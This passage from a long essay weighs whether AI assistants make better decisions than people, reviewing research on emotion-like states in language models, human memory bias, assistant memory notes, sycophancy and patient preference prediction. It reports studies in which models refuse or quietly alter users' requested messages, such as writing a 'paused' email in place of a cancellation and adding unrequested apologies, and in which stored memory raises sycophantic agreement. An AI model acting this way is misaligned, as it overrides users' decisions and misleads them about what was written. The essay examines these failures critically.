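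The bodily part of the somatic marker hypothesis is the weakest. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* argues that the evidence is overwhelmingly against bodily responses having an important role in producing emotions. Damasio can reply that the brain can bypass the body through an "as-if loop", but the more often it does so, the less a somatic marker differs from any other learned evaluation in the brain.

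Still, the patients are a serious problem for P1, because they had less emotion and intact intelligence, and their lives did not go better. They would be stronger evidence against P1 if the damage had clearly affected only emotion, but Fellows and Farah's result makes that doubtful. The patients also don't show that every decision-maker needs emotion. They had lost something that their decisions had probably relied on since childhood, and a system that learned to choose in another way might never have relied on it.

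### Emotions as a source of knowledge about value

Some philosophers defend emotion without relying on the brain research. Ronald de Sousa, in *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987), argues that emotions direct attention. Someone choosing between two cities could consider endless facts about them, and logic alone doesn't determine which facts to consider or when to stop. If she is worried about her sister's health, she will notice the flight times and ignore the number of museums.

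Martha Nussbaum argues in *Upheavals of Thought* (2001) that emotions are judgements of value. Grief, for example, is the judgement that someone who mattered greatly to one's own life is gone. Christine Tappolet, in *Emotions, Values, and Agency* (2016), compares emotions to perceptions instead. On this view, a frightened person experiences something as dangerous much as she might see something as red. Like perceptions, emotions can be wrong, and they can persist after a person learns they are wrong, as when someone stays afraid of a spider she knows to be harmless.

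If any of these views is right, removing emotion from a decision can remove evidence. Suppose our user feels a sudden dread when she imagines telling her sister about the move. This might show her that she values the good outcome at 65 rather than 80, which would change the right choice in our earlier calculation. (It might also show only that she hates awkward conversations.)

A defender of the assistant can reply that a system could represent these values without feeling them. A colour-blind person can learn that ripe tomatoes are red and sort them with an instrument that measures light. Similarly, an assistant could learn from millions of descriptions of homesickness that people who are close to their families often regret moving away. It could then give heavy weight to her distance from her sister without missing anyone itself.

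I think this reply refutes the claim that the decision-maker itself must feel. But it doesn't show that feelings are unnecessary, because the descriptions came from people who had them. The instrument that sorts tomatoes can measure the wavelength of the light, which doesn't depend on how anyone sees it. The best evidence of how much the distance matters to this particular woman may be her reactions to it, so the assistant needs her emotions more than it needs its own.

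### What it would mean for an assistant to have no emotions

P2 could mean that the assistant feels nothing, but nobody knows how to establish this. An assistant's statement that it is happy to help, or that it has no feelings, proves little because it learned to write from people who say such things.

The argument needs P2 only because emotion is supposed to distort choices. It therefore depends on whether the assistant has internal states that affect its choices as emotions affect ours, not on whether the assistant feels anything. A system that felt nothing could still take more risks after reading something cheerful, and it would then have the defect described in P1.

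We might expect a language model to have such states because it learns to predict what people write, and an angry customer writes a different letter from a satisfied one. A model that keeps track of a character's emotions will predict the character's next words better. Later training teaches the model to write as a helpful assistant, and the same mechanism may then affect what the assistant writes.

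### Emotion representations in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic looked for this machinery inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started with 171 words for emotions, such as "calm" and "desperate". For each word, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character felt that emotion. They then recorded the model's internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers, as it processed the stories.

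To isolate an emotion, the researchers averaged the model's internal activity over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text. The remaining pattern is an "emotion vector", a direction in the model's internal activity associated with that emotion.

The vectors responded to more than emotional words. In one test, the researchers gave the model a message from someone who had taken Tylenol for back pain, and changed only the number of milligrams. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, which has the same title (2026), the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active as the dose rose to a dangerous level.

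The researchers then tested whether the vectors affected preferences. They wrote 64 activities and asked the model to choose between every pair, in both orders, for a total of 4,032 choices. They used the results to give each activity an Elo score, a rating used in chess, which rises when the model chooses that activity. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low (−0.74).

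A correlation could mean only that the model recognises which activities are pleasant, so the researchers added an emotion vector to the model's internal activations while it processed half the activities, then repeated the comparisons. Adding "blissful" raised those activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons against an equally rated rival would now win about 77% with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile" added.

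Sofroniew and colleagues call these states "functional emotions" and say that they do not imply any felt experience. Stimulating some of them also made misconduct more likely in tests. This intervention was much more direct than anything a user can do, so it shows that these states can change choices, but not how much an ordinary conversation changes them. The choices also concerned what the model itself preferred to do, which is different from recommending a job.

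The study also found that, unlike human moods, the vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the passage the model is processing or about to write. It found no sign of a persistent background mood. But the model can refer back to earlier text in its context window, so an angry message can still influence an answer several messages later, even though nothing like anger has lasted in between.

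### The gambling task with language models

Ho and colleagues tested this influence by giving the Iowa Gambling Task to language models. They had each model write a short scene that would evoke an emotion, such as anger or happiness, without naming it, then placed the scene in the conversation as if the model were describing its own situation. As a check, they had six models rate how pleasant and how intense the emotion was, and used the four that separated anger from sadness reasonably well, all small models that anyone can download.

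Each model played in three versions. In one it saw only its past results, in another it also wrote out its reasoning, and in the third it kept notes on its strategy. The researchers ran each arrangement 18 times. Without any emotional scene, the models learned to prefer the good decks, as healthy people do.

The emotional scenes had no significant effect on average, but anger made a difference in particular cases. When the model GPT-oss-20b kept notes and chose badly in the first 20 rounds, it was less likely to change course if it had started with an angry scene. When models saw only their past results, Qwen2.5-7B settled into repeating one deck about 11 rounds earlier after an angry scene, while GPT-oss-20b settled later. These changes did not reliably lead to worse choices afterwards.

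This is weak evidence for P2, because eighteen runs can easily miss a modest effect when a model's choices vary as much as these did. Famous tasks are also awkward tests of language models, because models have probably seen many of them in training, as Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*. They built less familiar versions of seven strategic games and added emotion vectors to small models' internal activity. This did change the models' choices, but often unstably and in ways that did not match people's.

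### Irrelevant pictures and investment choices

Single decisions give clearer results. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) asked eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, to choose repeatedly between a bond and a stock. The bond always paid $3, while the stock either paid $10 or lost $10. A good stock paid $10 three-quarters of the time and a bad one a quarter of the time, and the model had to learn from the outcomes which kind it had.

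Before each choice, Zheng showed the model a picture and had it describe the memories or events the picture brought to mind. The pictures ranged from a marriage proposal to a murder scene, and human volunteers had rated how positive each one was. Zheng told the model that the pictures were unrelated to the investment. After each payment, the model estimated the probability that the stock was good.

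We can work out what a model should choose from its own estimate. Suppose it thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the stock is good:

Chance that the stock pays $10: 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = **0.6**

Average payment from the stock: 0.6 × $10 − 0.4 × $10 = **$2**

The bond pays $3, so a model should choose it if the goal is to make money. The stock becomes the better choice only when the estimate rises above 0.8.

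Positive pictures made the models choose the stock more often. Zheng reports an effect of 16.8 percentage points, calculated by multiplying the estimated effect of one step on a ten-step positivity scale by ten. The models chose the stock less than 40% of the time after the most negative pictures and about 52% of the time after the most positive. Their probability estimates stayed close to the correct values whatever the picture, so a picture of a celebration could affect a model's choice even when the model had estimated the chances well.

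The pictures caused only part of the gap between the models' estimates and their choices. When Zheng removed the pictures, the models still chose the stock more often than their own estimates justified. Some of the pictures' effect may be association rather than anything like emotion. A photograph of the investor Warren Buffett smiling beside piles of cash can suggest rising share prices, and pictures of financial markets had the largest effect. But sports pictures, which contain nothing about shares, also affected the choices.

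Zheng found a similar spillover from training. He further trained one copy of GPT-4o-mini on invented positive restaurant reviews and another on invented negative ones. The first copy then chose the stock 51% of the time and the second 42%, although the reviews were irrelevant to the choice.

### Emotional phrases and moral verdicts

People who ask an assistant for personal advice may describe their feelings. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) tested how such descriptions affect the moral judgments of seven models. The study added a phrase such as "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse" to each of 4,678 debatable situations that people had posted on a Reddit forum for moral disputes. The models then rated how acceptable the behaviour was on a scale from 1 to 7.

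Positive emotions generally raised the ratings and negative ones lowered them. Ratings from Qwen-3-8B, a small model, changed the most, by +1.21 and −1.15 points. GPT-5.1's changed by only +0.12 and −0.24.

A change in the rating isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who feels remorse while cutting off her foster parents may deserve a gentler judgement than someone who enjoys it, and remorse raised the models' ratings even though it is a negative emotion. Saim and Jiang therefore ran a stricter test on groups of four claims, two reasonable and two unreasonable. For example, a woman might expect her boyfriend to take her to dinner because it is their anniversary, or because she cheated on him. They added the same emotion to every claim in a group, so the emotion was no reason to rank the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones.

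Llama-3.1-8B reversed the ranking in 20% of the groups when the emotion was negative, the highest rate in the study. The more capable models reversed it much less often. GPT-5.1 did so in 3% of the groups with a negative emotion and 4% with a positive one.

For comparison, four people rated 100 of the Reddit situations. Their average rating was 3.82 without an added emotion, 4.02 with a positive one and 4.07 with a negative one, so they did not share the models' general tendency to rate behaviour lower when a negative emotion was added. Four people are too few to represent people in general, and they did not take the stricter test, but the result is a reason not to assume that models judge less emotionally than people do.

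### When a model reasons about the emotion

In Zheng's experiment too, the GPT-5 models were less susceptible than the older ones, which suggests that the problem may shrink as models improve. Tak and colleagues found a complication when they gave a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, choices between a guaranteed amount and a gamble. With no emotion in the prompt, it nearly always took whichever option paid more on average. When they told it to be afraid, it almost never gambled, however good the gamble was. When they told it to be angry, it gambled more often, even when the gamble was worth less on average than the guaranteed amount.

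One of the choices was between a guaranteed $5 and a 10% chance of $100, which is worth $10 on average. In an illustration of the model's reasoning, it works out that the gamble is better, then declines it because the user wants it to show fear. This looks more like following an instruction than being overcome by fear. Tak and colleagues conclude that the ability to reason, which made the model's choices more rational under neutral conditions, also made it more sensitive to emotional steering. A better reasoner may ignore an irrelevant wedding photograph but still justify a choice that fits the mood it thinks the user has asked for.

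### The calm adviser and the upset user

If P2 means that nothing in the assistant works as an emotion does, it is false of at least some models. A more modest advantage survives. An assistant has no personal stake in our user's decision. It will not miss her sister, lose her pension or lie awake before her operation, so it lacks the integral emotions that come from having something to lose. It also doesn't become tired and irritable after eight hours of comparing rents. (In Anthropic's study, the "desperate" vector did become active when Claude noticed that it was using up the amount of text allowed for a task, but this is a response to a limit rather than fatigue.)

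But the user can bring emotion into the conversation. If she writes to the assistant just after a quarrel with her manager, her message will probably be angry, and it will be the assistant's main source of information about her job. The assistant's answer may then reflect the quarrel even if the assistant has no stake in it. This problem differs from sycophancy, because an angry message could affect the recommendation even if the assistant isn't trying to please her.

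She can reduce the risk by asking again the next day, in a new conversation, with a plain description of the offer. If the recommendation changes although the facts have not, she has learned that her wording was affecting it. Getting the same answer twice is less informative, because the assistant may have another bias that doesn't depend on her mood.

She can also ask for probabilities and make the final calculation herself. In Zheng's experiment, the models would have earned significantly more if they had acted on their own estimates, but instructing them to use only those estimates did not close the gap. The user could ask how likely people in her position are to stay in a new job, preferably before telling the assistant about her week, and then apply her own values to the answer. She would still have to decide whether the good outcome is worth 65 or 80 to her, and her sadness about her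 sister may be some of her best evidence for that.

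## Whether an assistant's memory is more reliable, and for what

How much our user expects to miss her sister depends partly on what she remembers of living near her. According to P3, errors in such memories lead people to choose badly, and according to P4, the assistant's memory is more reliable. Part of an assistant's memory works like a recording, but the rest does not, and neither does human memory.

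### How human memory misleads decisions

When people remember an event, they partly reconstruct it, and information they learned afterwards can slip in. In 1974, the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed 150 students a short film of a car accident. They asked one group how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other and another how fast they were going when they "hit" each other. They didn't ask the third group about speed. A week later, they asked everyone whether they had seen broken glass. The film showed none, but 16 of the 50 students who had read "smashed" said yes, compared with 7 of the 50 who had read "hit" and 6 of the 50 in the third group. (Some of them may have been guessing rather than remembering.)

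People also tend to remember what they chose as better than it was. Mather, Shafir and Johnson (2000) had people choose between pairs of options, such as two job candidates, each with a list of good and bad features. When participants later recalled which feature belonged to which option, they tended to assign the good ones to the option they had chosen and the bad ones to the other. Henkel and Mather (2007) then misled people about what they had chosen, and they remembered the option they believed they had picked more favourably. Someone who turned down a job in another city may therefore remember it as worse than it was, and learn too little from the decision.

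According to the peak-end rule, people judge a past episode mainly by its most intense moment and its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted. In a study consistent with this rule, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) asked 32 men to hold a hand in painfully cold water (14°C) for 60 seconds. In another trial, the men did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more.

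Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) found the same pattern in 154 patients who rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy. The patients' later judgements of the total pain reflected how much it hurt at the worst moment and in the last three minutes. The length of the examination made little difference, though it ranged from 4 minutes to more than an hour. In a randomised trial with 682 patients, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) added up to three minutes of milder discomfort at the end for half of them. Those patients rated the whole examination as less unpleasant, at 4.4 out of 10 compared with 4.9 for the others, and were somewhat more likely to come back for another one.

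P3 is plainly true of the men in the cold-water experiment, who chose extra pain with no benefit. It is less clearly true of the colonoscopy patients. They misjudged their total discomfort, but this may have helped them decide to have another useful examination. So a less accurate memory doesn't always lead to a worse decision.

### What training leaves in the model

An assistant's memory from training is the kind most like ours. The model retains a fact only through its effect on the model's predictions, and doesn't keep the training texts to look things up in. It usually gets a fact right if the fact appeared in thousands of texts, as the capital of France did. If a fact appeared once or never, such as the notice period at a particular small firm, the model may invent a plausible answer, which researchers call hallucination. The invented answer can read as fluently as a correct one.

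Training also ends on a certain date, so a model may give last year's tax threshold unless it searches for the new one. Its general knowledge is far broader than any person's, which helps with questions such as how a pension works, but none of that knowledge is about our user.

### What the model can read at once

The context window is more like a recording, because it holds the exact words that the user typed. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has a window of one million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. A token is a word or part of a word, so this is roughly 750,000 English words, and our user could paste in years of messages.

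A model can still overlook something in its context window. In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that models used information at the beginning and end of a long text better than information in the middle. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025) notes that some newer models almost always find a single planted fact, but that this accuracy may not carry over to harder tasks.

LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* describes a harder test, MRCR, in which a model has to reproduce one of several very similar passages in a long artificial conversation, such as the second of several poems about tapirs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the company's own results for a version with eight such passages. In conversations of between about half a million and a million tokens, Astra scored 96.3% and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8%. In conversations half as long, they scored 100% and 91.5%. I doubt that anyone who had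 read such a conversation once could score nearly as high.

Answering questions about a long text is different from copying a passage out of it. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on documents of about 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. At the greater length, the median fall in accuracy was 10.4 percentage points, and most models invented answers more often when asked about things that were not in the documents. GLM 4.5 Air's rate of invented answers rose from 3% to 12%, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 42% to 54%. Both models are older than Astra, so these rates may not apply to it.

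Researchers seldom give people the same task as models. *DiaLong* (Bianchi, Aslan and Saito, 2026) describes a task designed for both, which is to read a long dialogue and judge which of 40 statements about it are true. The paper concludes that the models tested needed better memories. But its dialogues average about 3,700 tokens, a length suited to models with context windows about 250 times smaller than Astra's.

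### Notes from earlier conversations

When a conversation is over, a later one can draw on it only through stored memory, which usually works in three steps:

1. **Writing.** The software saves a short note about the user, or a summary of the conversation.
2. **Selecting.** When a new conversation starts, the software adds all the notes to the context window, or only those that seem related to the new message.
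3. **Using.** The model reads the notes along with the message and either applies them or ignores them.

The first step discards most of what the user said. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 notes from the ChatGPT histories of 80 volunteers. The notes came from conversations containing 22,971 messages, which is about one note for every eleven messages. Users had asked for 4% of the notes, and ChatGPT had saved the rest unprompted.

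Dash and colleagues used another model to compare the notes with what the users had written. The model classified 77% of the notes as repeating or paraphrasing the user's words, 14% as reasonable inferences, and 9% as having weak support or none, although some of that 9% may have come from uploaded files that the model did not have. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana, which is probably true. Another note recorded a fear of failure, particularly in major career decisions. If a user admits to such a fear once, on a bad evening, the note may affect every later answer about her career.

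Filtering an assistant's notes can remove useful ones along with irrelevant ones. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models invented notes about a user, followed by a question. In some tests, a good answer needed the notes, as when a user asks for a recipe and a note records that she is vegetarian. In others, the notes were irrelevant, and the model failed if they affected its answer. The researchers then filtered the notes by how closely their meaning matched the question. The strictest filter cut failures caused by irrelevant notes from 50% to 0%, but failures to use a relevant note rose from 20% to 97% because the filter had removed nearly all the relevant notes too.

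Without a filter, models differed greatly in how well they used their notes. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to use relevant notes properly in 2% of tests, GPT-5.2 in 23% and GPT-4o in 53%. GPT-5.2 was best at ignoring irrelevant notes, failing in 4% of tests, while the median model failed in 53%. Pulipaka and colleagues had searched for cases that caused trouble and counted a model as misusing irrelevant notes if it did so in any of three attempts, so these are not everyday failure rates.

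In more ordinary simulated conversations, *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) found that assistants given facts about a user drew on them in 40% to 81% of conversations, depending on the model. The study measured this crudely, by counting shared words, which gave rates of 11% to 28% even for assistants that had received no facts. Still, even a perfectly stored fact doesn't help the user if the model doesn't use it.

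A note can also be accurate when the software writes it and false a year later. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) therefore introduces Memora, a test in which the model must combine information from several conversations and avoid using memories that later conversations have made invalid. According to *Locomo-Plus* (2026), most tests mainly check whether a system can retrieve what the user explicitly stated, not whether it recognises what this implies. Our user may mention that she drives her sister to hospital every month without ever typing that moving would end this, which is the important thing to remember.

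### Memory and agreement

Even relevant notes can make advice worse if the model uses them to work out what the user would like to hear. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, using two weeks of real chatbot conversations from 38 American students. They gave five models ten descriptions of personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong. They counted how often the answers did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

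| Model | No information about the user | Change with a memory profile | Change with the full conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 points | +12 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 points | +2 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 points | +4 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | No significant change | +25 points |

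For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversation it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information itself. GPT 5.1's results show that a model can have a memory of the user without becoming more agreeable. But a user can't easily tell whether memory makes her assistant more agreeable, and she may be more willing to follow an answer that mentions her circumstances.

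Stored memory makes sycophancy harder to notice because the assistant can agree with a belief that the user hasn't repeated, as *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) points out. For example, if our user once typed that her manager was sabotaging her, the assistant could assume this in later advice without her mentioning it again. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) found that once an agent has rewritten a user's claim as guidance for itself, the claim is harder to control and the agent applies it to unrelated subjects.

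An assistant's memory can also include corrections. In *Recalling Too Well* (2026), a memory system called Zep led to sycophantic answers on moral questions 24.8% of the time, but 15.7% when the assistant had pushed back in the original conversation. The rate fell further when the user withdrew the claim herself. So if our user no longer thinks her manager is sabotaging her, she should tell the assistant and check that the old note is gone.

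### Past conversations against present wishes

An assistant can also give too much weight to what the user wanted earlier. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) had six models talk with a simulated executive about his decision to remove an employee called Alex. In most of the conversations, the executive defended the decision, sometimes with doubts, and then asked for an email offering Alex the job back. In the others, he came to regret the decision but asked for an announcement ruling out Alex's return. Each model had 45 conversations.

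GPT-5.5 wrote the requested message every time, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4-Pro 44 times, GLM-5 34 times and Kimi K2.6 26 times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it only 4 times and usually asked the executive to explain or reconsider instead. When Yang made the same requests without any earlier conversation, the five models he tested always complied, so they did not generally refuse this kind of task. Of the messages the models wrote, 36% contained changes nobody had asked for, such as an added apology.

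Asking an executive why he changed his mind may be good advice, especially as he gave no reason, but writing a different decision into his email is much harder to defend. In a second scenario, a founder decided during the conversation to keep her company private and asked for an email telling the board. The model wrote that email in only 9 of the 90 responses. In 36, it wrote an email saying the plan to go public was only paused or delayed, and in the other 45 it wrote no email.

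Yang then tested with 360 adults whether people would send such a message. Each participant imagined having invested in a start-up, used an AI assistant to write a letter supporting it, and later decided to withdraw. For 60 of them, the assistant answered a request for a cancellation letter with a letter that only suspended the investment. Forty-five of the 60 sent it, and 11 of these said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel. As a group, the 60 gave the assistant no higher a rating for questioning their decision than participants whose assistant had complied.

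The other 34 who sent the letter said afterwards that they preferred to suspend the investment. They may have read it and agreed, since 43% of participants with the compliant assistant also ended up preferring suspension. The assistant's replies were scripted, the money was imaginary, and participants could not edit the letter themselves. The earlier exchanges were part of the same conversation, so the study did not test stored notes. But it shows how a user can approve a message that doesn't carry out the decision she asked for. Our user might spend an hour explaining why she should stay, change her mind and ask for an acceptance, but then send a polite email requesting more time.

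### The value of forgetting

A better memory doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. A few people can recall what they did on almost any day of their adult lives. Jill Price, the first such person researchers described, called the ability a burden. Patihis and colleagues (2013) tested 20 of these people and found them about as prone to false memories as anyone else. More information doesn't necessarily improve predictions either. In Grove's comparison, experts did worse relative to formulas when they had material from an interview.

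Forgetting may even be useful. John Anderson and Lael Schooler (1991) studied newspaper headlines, parents' speech to children and one man's email, and found that the longer a word or name had gone unused, the less likely it was to come up again. Human memory fades in a similar pattern, which makes recent and frequently used information easier to find. A stored note doesn't fade unless someone designs the software that way.

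People's values also change, and by more than they expect. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. At every age, people reported that their personalities, values and preferences had changed more in the past ten years than others of similar starting age predicted theirs would in the next ten. If our user told an assistant at 25 that her career came first, the record is good evidence of what she valued at 25. At 35, it could lead the assistant to advise someone who no longer exists. (Inferring what she values from what she has chosen is difficult even when the choices are recent.)

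On the other hand, someone who forgets may repeat her mistakes. If our user has decided to leave her job every January and talked herself out of it every March, a record of this would help her. She may also want the assistant to hold her to an earlier decision. Yang describes a programmer who wanted to learn and so had told an assistant not to write complete code. When he later asked for some, it refused, and he was delighted. He had set that rule himself, whereas the models in Yang's experiments had inferred what the executive and the founder ought to want.

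In *Delete* (2009), Viktor Mayer-Schönberger argued that digital information should have expiry dates, partly so that people can move on from their pasts. An assistant could adopt a milder version by dating each note and asking the user whether it is still true before relying on it in a major decision. This would keep the evidence about January and March while letting her say that her career no longer comes first.

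### A perfect record of complaints

Suppose our user worked 230 days in the past year, of which 30 were bad and 200 were fine or good. She complained to the assistant on 20 of the bad days but mentioned only 2 of the 200, because people rarely open an assistant to report that their day went fine.

Bad days in the job: 30 ÷ 230 = **13%**

Bad days in the assistant's record: 20 ÷ 22 = **91%**

The assistant could recall all 22 messages word for word and still have a badly distorted picture of the job. The record has a large bias, in the sense used earlier, because the error arose when she decided what to type. Neither a longer context window nor asking the question again would reduce it. If the software condenses the messages into a note that she is unhappy at work, the assistant will also be unable to notice that most of the complaints concerned one project, which ended in June.

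Her memory is distorted too, since the worst day and the past week probably dominate it. But she was there on the good days and may remember them if someone asks what she would miss. An assistant that asked this before recommending the move would correct some of the bias in its memory and hers.

She could also make a better record by scoring each working day out of ten for a few weeks. The colonoscopy patients' ratings were more informative than their memories because the patients rated every minute, including the dull ones. The assistant could store her scores exactly and average them without giving extra weight to the worst day or the last. One humiliating afternoon may reasonably matter more to her than a month of pleasant lunches, so she would still have to decide whether the average is the right measure.

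## Whether an assistant can know what its user values

Even with a complete record of our user's days at work and an accurate forecast of rents in the new city, the assistant can't work out whether she should move, because that depends on whether a good outcome there is worth 65 or 80 to her. The objection from values is that an assistant can't use predictions to choose between options until someone decides what the outcomes are worth.

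The reply is that what a user values is also a fact, which an assistant could learn. It might ask her, infer her values from her past choices, or predict them from what similar people want.

### Asking the user

A user can tell the assistant what matters to her. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) describes a medical test of this. The researchers gave four models descriptions of patients and added a sentence about what the patient cared about, such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life". Each model recommended a treatment and scored how aggressive the treatment was from 1 to 5, so the researchers could compare its recommendations with and without the stated preference.

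A sentence like that leaves out how much of one thing a person would give up for another. One person who agrees with it would give up a month of life to avoid constant nausea, and another would give up two years. If a treatment adds six months of life but causes constant nausea, the first person should accept it and the second should refuse.

The assistant could ask about particular trade-offs instead, but the answers depend partly on the question. In experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971), many people preferred a bet with a high chance of a small prize to one with a low chance of a large prize, yet asked a higher price to sell the second bet. An assistant would get opposite rankings from these people depending on whether it asked which bet they preferred or what each bet was worth. People seem to work out some of their values as they answer, so there may have been no settled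 figure for the assistant to discover.

### Inferring values from choices

An assistant could also judge our user's values by what she does instead of what she says. Economists call the preferences that explain a person's choices her revealed preferences. AI researchers use a related method, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program looks for goals that would explain the behaviour it observes. Choices can be better evidence than statements because they usually require giving something up. For example, someone who drives five hours every month to see her sister probably gives better evidence that she loves her than someone who only says so.

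However, the same choice can fit very different values. Suppose that last year our user turned down a better-paid job in another city. Either of these sets of values, in points on her own scale, would explain her refusal:

| | Values A | Values B |
|---|---|---|
| Higher pay | +10 | +10 |
| Living far from her sister | −15 | −2 |
| Leaving colleagues she likes | −2 | −15 |
| **Total for moving** | **−7** | **−7** |

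Now she gets another offer with the same pay rise and the same distance from her sister, but this time her colleagues are moving too.

Values A: 10 − 15 = **−5**, so she should stay

Values B: 10 − 2 = **+8**, so she should move

An assistant that knows only about last year's refusal can't tell which recommendation is right. It could narrow down the possibilities by observing more choices, so the method works better for films than for jobs, because one person may choose hundreds of films.

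She may also have made a mistake. If she refused because she wrongly believed that the firm was about to close, her refusal shows what she believed and perhaps nothing about how she feels about her sister or her colleagues. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) proved more generally that any pattern of behaviour fits many combinations of goals and ways of pursuing them, and that choosing the simplest explanation does not single out the right one. A man who keeps losing at chess may want to win but play badly, or he may want to lose and be good at losing. We favour the first explanation because we already make assumptions about what people want and how they go wrong, and an assistant would need similar assumptions to work out what its user values.

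### Predicting patients' wishes

Medicine offers the best-studied test of whether anyone can predict what another person wants. When a patient can no longer decide, doctors in most American states turn to a surrogate, usually a relative, who is supposed to choose as the patient would have. Researchers test surrogates by separately asking them and the patients the same hypothetical questions, such as whether doctors should restart the patient's heart if it stopped during a long coma.

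A 2006 review by Shalowitz and colleagues covered 16 of these studies, with 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports that the surrogates predicted the patient's choice about 68% of the time. Surrogates the patients had chosen did no better than those appointed by law. Discussing the patient's preferences beforehand didn't help either, although the evidence on this is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a study of 50 pairs in which surrogates who had discussed preferences were substantially more accurate. Across the studies in that later review, agreement ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%.

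Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a rule that used no information about the individual. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse. The rule matched patients' choices in 78.5% of cases, compared with 78.4% for surrogates on the same scenarios. These scenarios were probably easier than average.

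A rule can reach this level without any information about how a person differs from others. In one American survey, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want doctors to keep them alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A predictor that answered "no" for everybody would be right about three-quarters of them and wrong about the rest, who most need someone to know their values.

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more refined system, the patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that they wanted to survey many people about imaginary medical situations and record facts such as their age, religion and education, along with their attitudes and experiences. A statistical model could then use the answers of similar people to estimate what a patient would want.

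Researchers built the first working patient preference predictor using machine learning and data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of health and ageing. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports that it predicted with up to 70.6% accuracy whether people would want resuscitation. The researchers trained three versions, one on demographic data, one on data that medical records are likely to contain, and one on richer information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' own partners.

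### A model trained on one person's words

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version that relies on the patient's own words. It gives the example of S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state, whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would have wanted to continue artificial feeding. Developers would further train a language model on her emails, social media posts, medical records or answers to questionnaires, then use it to predict what she would choose. The personalised model might predict that S would accept feeding even if the statistical predictor showed that most women like her would refuse it.

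The team had not yet completed and tested a detailed prototype by April 2026, according to *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports that Starke and Jox, two of the Swiss predictor's developers, worry that the model could fall back on the views most common in its original training data. *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors* gives this worry some support, citing evidence that general models vary their answers too little from person to person when they simulate people. Researchers hope that adding personal information will correct this.

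Earp and colleagues are encouraged by a study in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave language models transcripts of long interviews with about a thousand people. The models matched people's survey answers about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. This score is relative, so if people repeated 80% of their own answers, the models got about 68% right (0.80 × 0.85).

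In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) replies that the study is poor evidence for the proposal. Park's models were given the whole interview, whereas a model trained on someone's emails keeps only the emails' effect on its predictions. An ordinary assistant is closer to Park's models, because it has the user's words in its context window.

So far, then, the predictors that researchers have tested do about as well as a close relative on yes-or-no questions, and sometimes a little better. This is a good reason to consult one about an unconscious patient. C1 needs more than this because it compares the assistant with the user herself, who can usually say what she wants. (Her answer today may not predict her later wishes perfectly. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' preferences about end-of-life care were stable, but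 about 30% changed unpredictably.)

### Correct predictions and the patient's own reasons

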